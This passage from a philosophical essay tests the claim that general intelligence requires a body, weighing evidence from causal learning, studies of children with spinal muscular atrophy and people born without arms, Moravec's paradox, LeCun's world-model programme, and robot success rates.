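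Ishita's evidence is weaker than her general argument. She cites the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" often fails to infer who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. She anticipates the reply that newer models can answer such questions, and suggests that their training data may state the facts in both directions. Even if she is right, it is hard to see how a body would help. Nobody sees or touches the logical relation between "mother of" and "son of", and a robot trained the same way on that sentence could make the same mistake.

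Her other example is that LLMs' scores on the ARC puzzles had levelled off below human performance. She wrote this in March 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did well on the later versions. Ishita could reply that Astra had something like ontic grounding during the games, since a wrong idea about the rules made it waste moves and could make it fail the level. Her definition allows errors to matter for "goal achievement" rather than survival. But if playing a simulated game is enough, ontic grounding doesn't require contact with the physical world.

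### Learning about causes

A more precise argument, from causal learning, is that a passive observer can learn which events occur together but not which events cause others, and that a system that only predicts its data will therefore miss the causal structure of the world.

Suppose a machine has a pump and a warning light. A technician checks it 100 times without touching anything. She finds both on 40 times, both off 40 times, only the pump on 10 times and only the light on 10 times. The pump is running in 40 of the 50 cases when the light is on, or 80%. Perhaps the pump controls the light, though not reliably, or the light's circuit controls the pump, or a hidden thermostat controls both.

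More checks of the same kind won't help. If the pump comes first, it runs with probability 0.5 and the light follows with probability 0.8, so the probability that both are on is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the light comes first, the calculation is the same with the roles exchanged. The two explanations therefore predict every possible set of records equally well.

The technician can learn more by switching the light on herself, at times chosen at random. Statisticians write this as $do(\text{light on})$ to distinguish it from merely seeing that the light is on:

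$$P(\text{pump on} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.8 \qquad P(\text{pump on} \mid do(\text{light on})) = \;?$$

The second probability depends on the wiring. If the pump controls the light, forcing the light on doesn't affect the pump, which still runs half the time.

| Wiring | Pump running when she sees the light on | Pump running when she forces the light on | Light on when she forces the pump on |
|---|---|---|---|
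| The pump controls the light | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| The light controls the pump | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| A thermostat controls both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

In 20 trials with the light forced on, she should find the pump running about 16 times if the light controls it and about 10 times if it doesn't. She can then force the pump on to tell the other two possibilities apart.

Observation can sometimes reveal causes without intervention if the records include a third variable. Suppose the light comes on whenever the pump runs or someone presses a test button, and people press the button without regard to the pump. Over all the records, the button and the pump are unrelated. Among the records with the light on, they become related, because if nobody pressed the button, the pump must have been running. If there are no hidden common causes, this pattern identifies the light as the effect. Astronomers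 also know a good deal about causes, although they can't experiment on stars.

A more important reply is that text records the results of interventions as well as observations. Repair manuals, recipes and reports of medical trials describe what happened when people changed something. To predict how the sentence "She switched the light on by hand, and the pump" continues, a model has to predict the result of an intervention. The model didn't carry out the experiment, but most people haven't carried out the experiments behind their own causal beliefs either, such as the belief that smoking causes cancer. The written record is biased and incomplete, since researchers are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and nobody has written about the wiring of most individual machines.

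For those, a system has to experiment, and current systems can. A coding assistant that suspects one line of causing a crash can delete it and run the program again. Astra also experimented when it pressed keys to work out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. So even if a general system must be able to act on something and observe the result, a program or a game can be enough for it to learn how to experiment.

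If nobody has recorded whether a new glue holds on wet glass, a system without a body can't find out by running a program. It would have to ask someone to try it, as a theoretical physicist relies on experimenters. This makes the system dependent and slow, which matters most in subjects where people learn by making many small adjustments, such as pottery. Relying on others doesn't prevent the system from understanding what an experiment is or what its result implies.

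### Stephen Hawking's body

Chen and colleagues reject the idea that general intelligence needs a body. They argue that people would attribute intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. Their real-life example is Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

Hawking shows that a person can *exercise* general intelligence with very little movement. But his motor neurone disease was diagnosed when he was 21, after two decades of walking, reaching and picking things up. He could have formed his concepts with a working body and kept them when it failed. Premise 2 is mainly about how a system acquires general intelligence, so his case is little evidence against it. The brain in the vat could also have formed its concepts through a body if it once had one. Even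 if people would call the alien intelligent, that doesn't show that such a being could exist without ever having perceived or handled anything.

Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, makes a different objection. As he understands the case for embodiment, general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, as Hawking did all his life, and nobody thinks bodies are special in themselves. Conner is right about Hawking, but this version of the requirement is easier for current systems to meet, because software gives feedback too.

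### Severe motor impairment from infancy

Children who have hardly ever been able to move are a better test case than Hawking. Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In type 1, symptoms begin in the first six months of life, and untreated children never learn to sit unaided.

Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 untreated children with SMA type 1, aged 3 to 11. None had ever sat unsupported. They had taken a reasoning test in which a child chooses the missing piece of a pattern from six options. Normally the child points, but here the examiner pointed at each option in turn and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary by moving an eye or eyebrow.

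The median IQ was 120, and no child scored below 100. On a movement scale from 0 to 64, the ten most severely affected children had a median score of 13 and the other twelve had a median of 32, but the two groups did equally well on the reasoning test. Movement and IQ were almost uncorrelated (0.015). Thirteen of the children also completed a grammar test in which they matched sentences to pictures, and their median score was exactly average.

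These results count against the idea that a child must crawl, grasp and stack blocks to reason normally. But the study has clear limits. With 22 children, only a correlation of about 0.42 or more would have been statistically significant. Zappa and colleagues had no control group, used a single type of reasoning problem, and could include only children with a reliable signal for yes and no. The children could also still act to some extent. Fifteen drove powered wheelchairs, some with a miniature joystick, and all of them could see, hear and feel.

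According to the systematic review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, an older study did have controls. In 2002, von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with SMA, along with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. Those with SMA had normal intelligence, and the adolescents among them scored higher than the controls. However, only 18 of the 96 had type 1, and some of those were borderline cases. Many children with the most severe form died before anyone could test them.

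Newer evidence is less reassuring. Drugs now keep many more children with type 1 alive and allow them to move more. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) assessed 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months. Fourteen (44%) had cognitive scores below 85, compared with about 16% of children in general. Strength and large movements weren't significantly related to these scores, but hand skill was, with a correlation of 0.65. Its correlation with language scores was 0.75. Biagi and colleagues mention theories that handling objects helps shape a child's thinking, which would predict this result.

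The link between handling things and thinking has several possible explanations. Handling things may improve thinking, children who think more quickly may handle things more, or the disease may affect both. The test may also create part of the link, because many tasks for toddlers require them to pick something up or point. Biagi and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks make it hard to distinguish a real delay from the indirect effects of weakness. The children in the earlier study were older and took a test that needed no hand movements, which may be why they did so much better.

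*Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with severe weakness, no speech and serious cognitive impairment, and suggests that the lack of movement and speech may have contributed to the impairment. Two cases can't establish that, and if lack of movement alone caused such impairment, it would be hard to explain the 22 children who could barely move and had normal or high scores.

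### People born without hands

Other studies examine whether people understand an action by imagining themselves doing it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that people born without arms are an obvious test. They should have trouble understanding hand movements if doing so depends on having made them.

In one common task, people decide whether a picture shows a left or a right hand. Most take longer when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own, and researchers took this to mean that people solve the task by imagining the movement. But in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, a man born without arms was as fast and accurate as other people, and the same awkward positions slowed him down. He had no memory of moving a hand, so the effect must be able to arise in some other way. However, Maimon-Mor, Schone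 and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with only one hand made more errors in such judgements than either two-handed people or people who had lost a hand later.

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) offers a way to reconcile results like these. The researchers compared eight people born without normal arms with 27 others. When an actress mimed familiar actions, such as cutting with scissors, the eight recognised them as efficiently as the others. When the researchers reduced the display to a few moving dots marking the body's joints, the eight were noticeably worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions. The researchers suggest that mentally imitating a movement helps people keep it in mind while they work out what it is, much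 as repeating a phone number helps them remember it.

On this account, experience of moving helps in difficult cases but isn't necessary for understanding. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly reports that some people born with paralysed faces recognise expressions perfectly well, but adds that they may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate.

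All these people perceive the world, and most of them can act on it with other parts of the body. Their cases and the studies of SMA make it doubtful that general intelligence requires normal experience of handling things. They provide much less evidence about whether it requires perception, and none about a system with no senses.

### Moravec's paradox

AI offers evidence that no human case can, because its abilities have developed in a different order from ours. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice how difficult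 they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and with effort, and mistake the effort for a sign that the problem is hard.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Yann LeCun said that LLMs succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere without human help.

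A second explanation is that developers had far more text than records of movement. The Gradient compares text and images to natural deposits that were already there to be used, and says that no comparable store of data exists for bodies acting in the world. If lack of data is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly as companies collect more of it, but if movement is harder in itself, the same amount of data should produce less skill in movement than in language.

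On either explanation, the paradox is a problem for premise 2. AI could do advanced mathematics before it could clear a table, which should be impossible if abstract thought has to rest on skill in perceiving and moving. A defender can reply that LLMs got their abstract abilities from people who had bodies. That is fair as a account of where the abilities came from, but the defender then has to give up the stronger claim that a system needs those skills itself, and accept that it can acquire at least some abstract abilities from records, whatever the people who made the records had to do first.

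### LeCun's programme

LeCun draws a different lesson from the paradox. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which aims to build world models from video. According to Kahn, he thinks that AI will never reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone, because planning requires a system to predict the consequences of its actions. (He avoids calling that level "general", since he denies that people have general intelligence.)

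Some video models predict every pixel of the next frame. LeCun wants to predict at a higher level of abstraction, closer to objects and concepts. Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day, and 1,000 pixels change from one frame to the next, 900 in the leaves and 100 around the ball. A model that has to predict pixels will spend most of its effort on the leaves, which are nearly unpredictable and rarely matter. In LeCun's approach, one network instead turns each frame into a vector $z$, and another predicts the next vector from the present one. Training reduces the distance between the prediction $\hat{z}$ and the vector for the frame that actually follows:

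$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The vectors can then keep the ball's position and leave out the leaves. Developers have to prevent the first network from giving every frame the same vector, which would reduce the loss to zero without the model learning anything.

To plan, the system also needs to take account of its own actions, so the predictor has to be a function of both the present state and an action $a$:

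$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

A robot fetching a cup from a shelf could run this function for several possible movements and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

Ordinary video, like text, records what others did. A film shows a hand tipping a glass and the water running out, but not the commands that moved the hand. A system can learn a great deal about falling and pouring from such records, but to learn the effects of its *own* commands, it needs logs from a robot or practice of its own. LeCun's programme therefore tests whether records richer than text are enough for most of what a system needs to know about the world. If its systems succeed mainly by watching, that will support the importance of perception but count against the view that concepts must come from handling things.

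### Robots outside the factory

Robots that combine a language model with vision and movement are the most direct test, since they meet the demand of premise 2's defenders. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad allows that an LLM that was also an independent robot would have a chance of grounding its words if it came close to passing his harder version of the Turing test. On this view, a system could learn language first and get a body later, the reverse of how children develop.

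Google DeepMind's humanoids at Mercedes-Benz fall well short of that test. Their 96% success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. If 24 of 25 trials succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. With 1,000 trials, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The task also involved a fixed set of parts in a fixed location, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the robots would handle unfamiliar objects in someone's kitchen.

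Even a reliable 96% would be low for housework. People wouldn't accept a human helper who dropped or misplaced one plate in every 25, and errors accumulate over a task. If a robot clears a table of 20 objects and handles each one correctly 96% of the time, it will finish without a mistake in only $0.96^{20}$, or 44%, of attempts. To do so nine times out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per object.

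For premise 2, the most informative robot tests would change one thing at a time. A robot that had practised with mugs in one laboratory could try new mugs there, then the same mugs in a different room, and then a new task such as folding a towel. Success with new mugs would show that it had learned more than the shapes of the mugs it practised with. If it could also follow instructions that combined familiar skills in a new way, its language model would probably be contributing something learned from text. Independent testers would need to choose the rooms and objects, since developers can easily tune a demonstration to a setting they know.

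### Whether more senses improve other reasoning

If general intelligence depends on perceiving and acting in the world, then giving a system cameras and robotic hands should also make it better at subjects like history, law and mathematics, because it would have better concepts to reason with. A defender of this view might expect the largest gains with words whose meanings derive from physical experience, such as "force" in a contract dispute or "balance" in an argument.

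Existing evidence gives this prediction little support. Training on images seems to have improved GPT-4's word ratings mainly on the scales closest to vision. The training that most clearly improved mathematics and programming used answers that a computer could check. Astra received the frames of the ARC-AGI-3 games as text, not pictures.

None of these is a controlled comparison. Commercial models differ in size, data and later training, so nobody can attribute a difference in reasoning to the images alone. A controlled experiment would train three copies of the same network. The first would get only text, the second the same text plus images or a robot's experience, and the third the same text plus an equal amount of extra text, to match the second copy's total training. If the copy with images did better than the copy with extra text at mathematics and contract law, and not just at reading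 floor plans, that would be strong evidence that perception helps with reasoning in general. If the two did equally well in those subjects, perception would look more like one domain among others.

Some researchers who think that current systems fall far short of people don't regard the lack of a body as the main reason. At Davos, Demis Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, but according to Kahn's report, the gaps he named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. A robot could have these gaps too, and a system might overcome them without a body.
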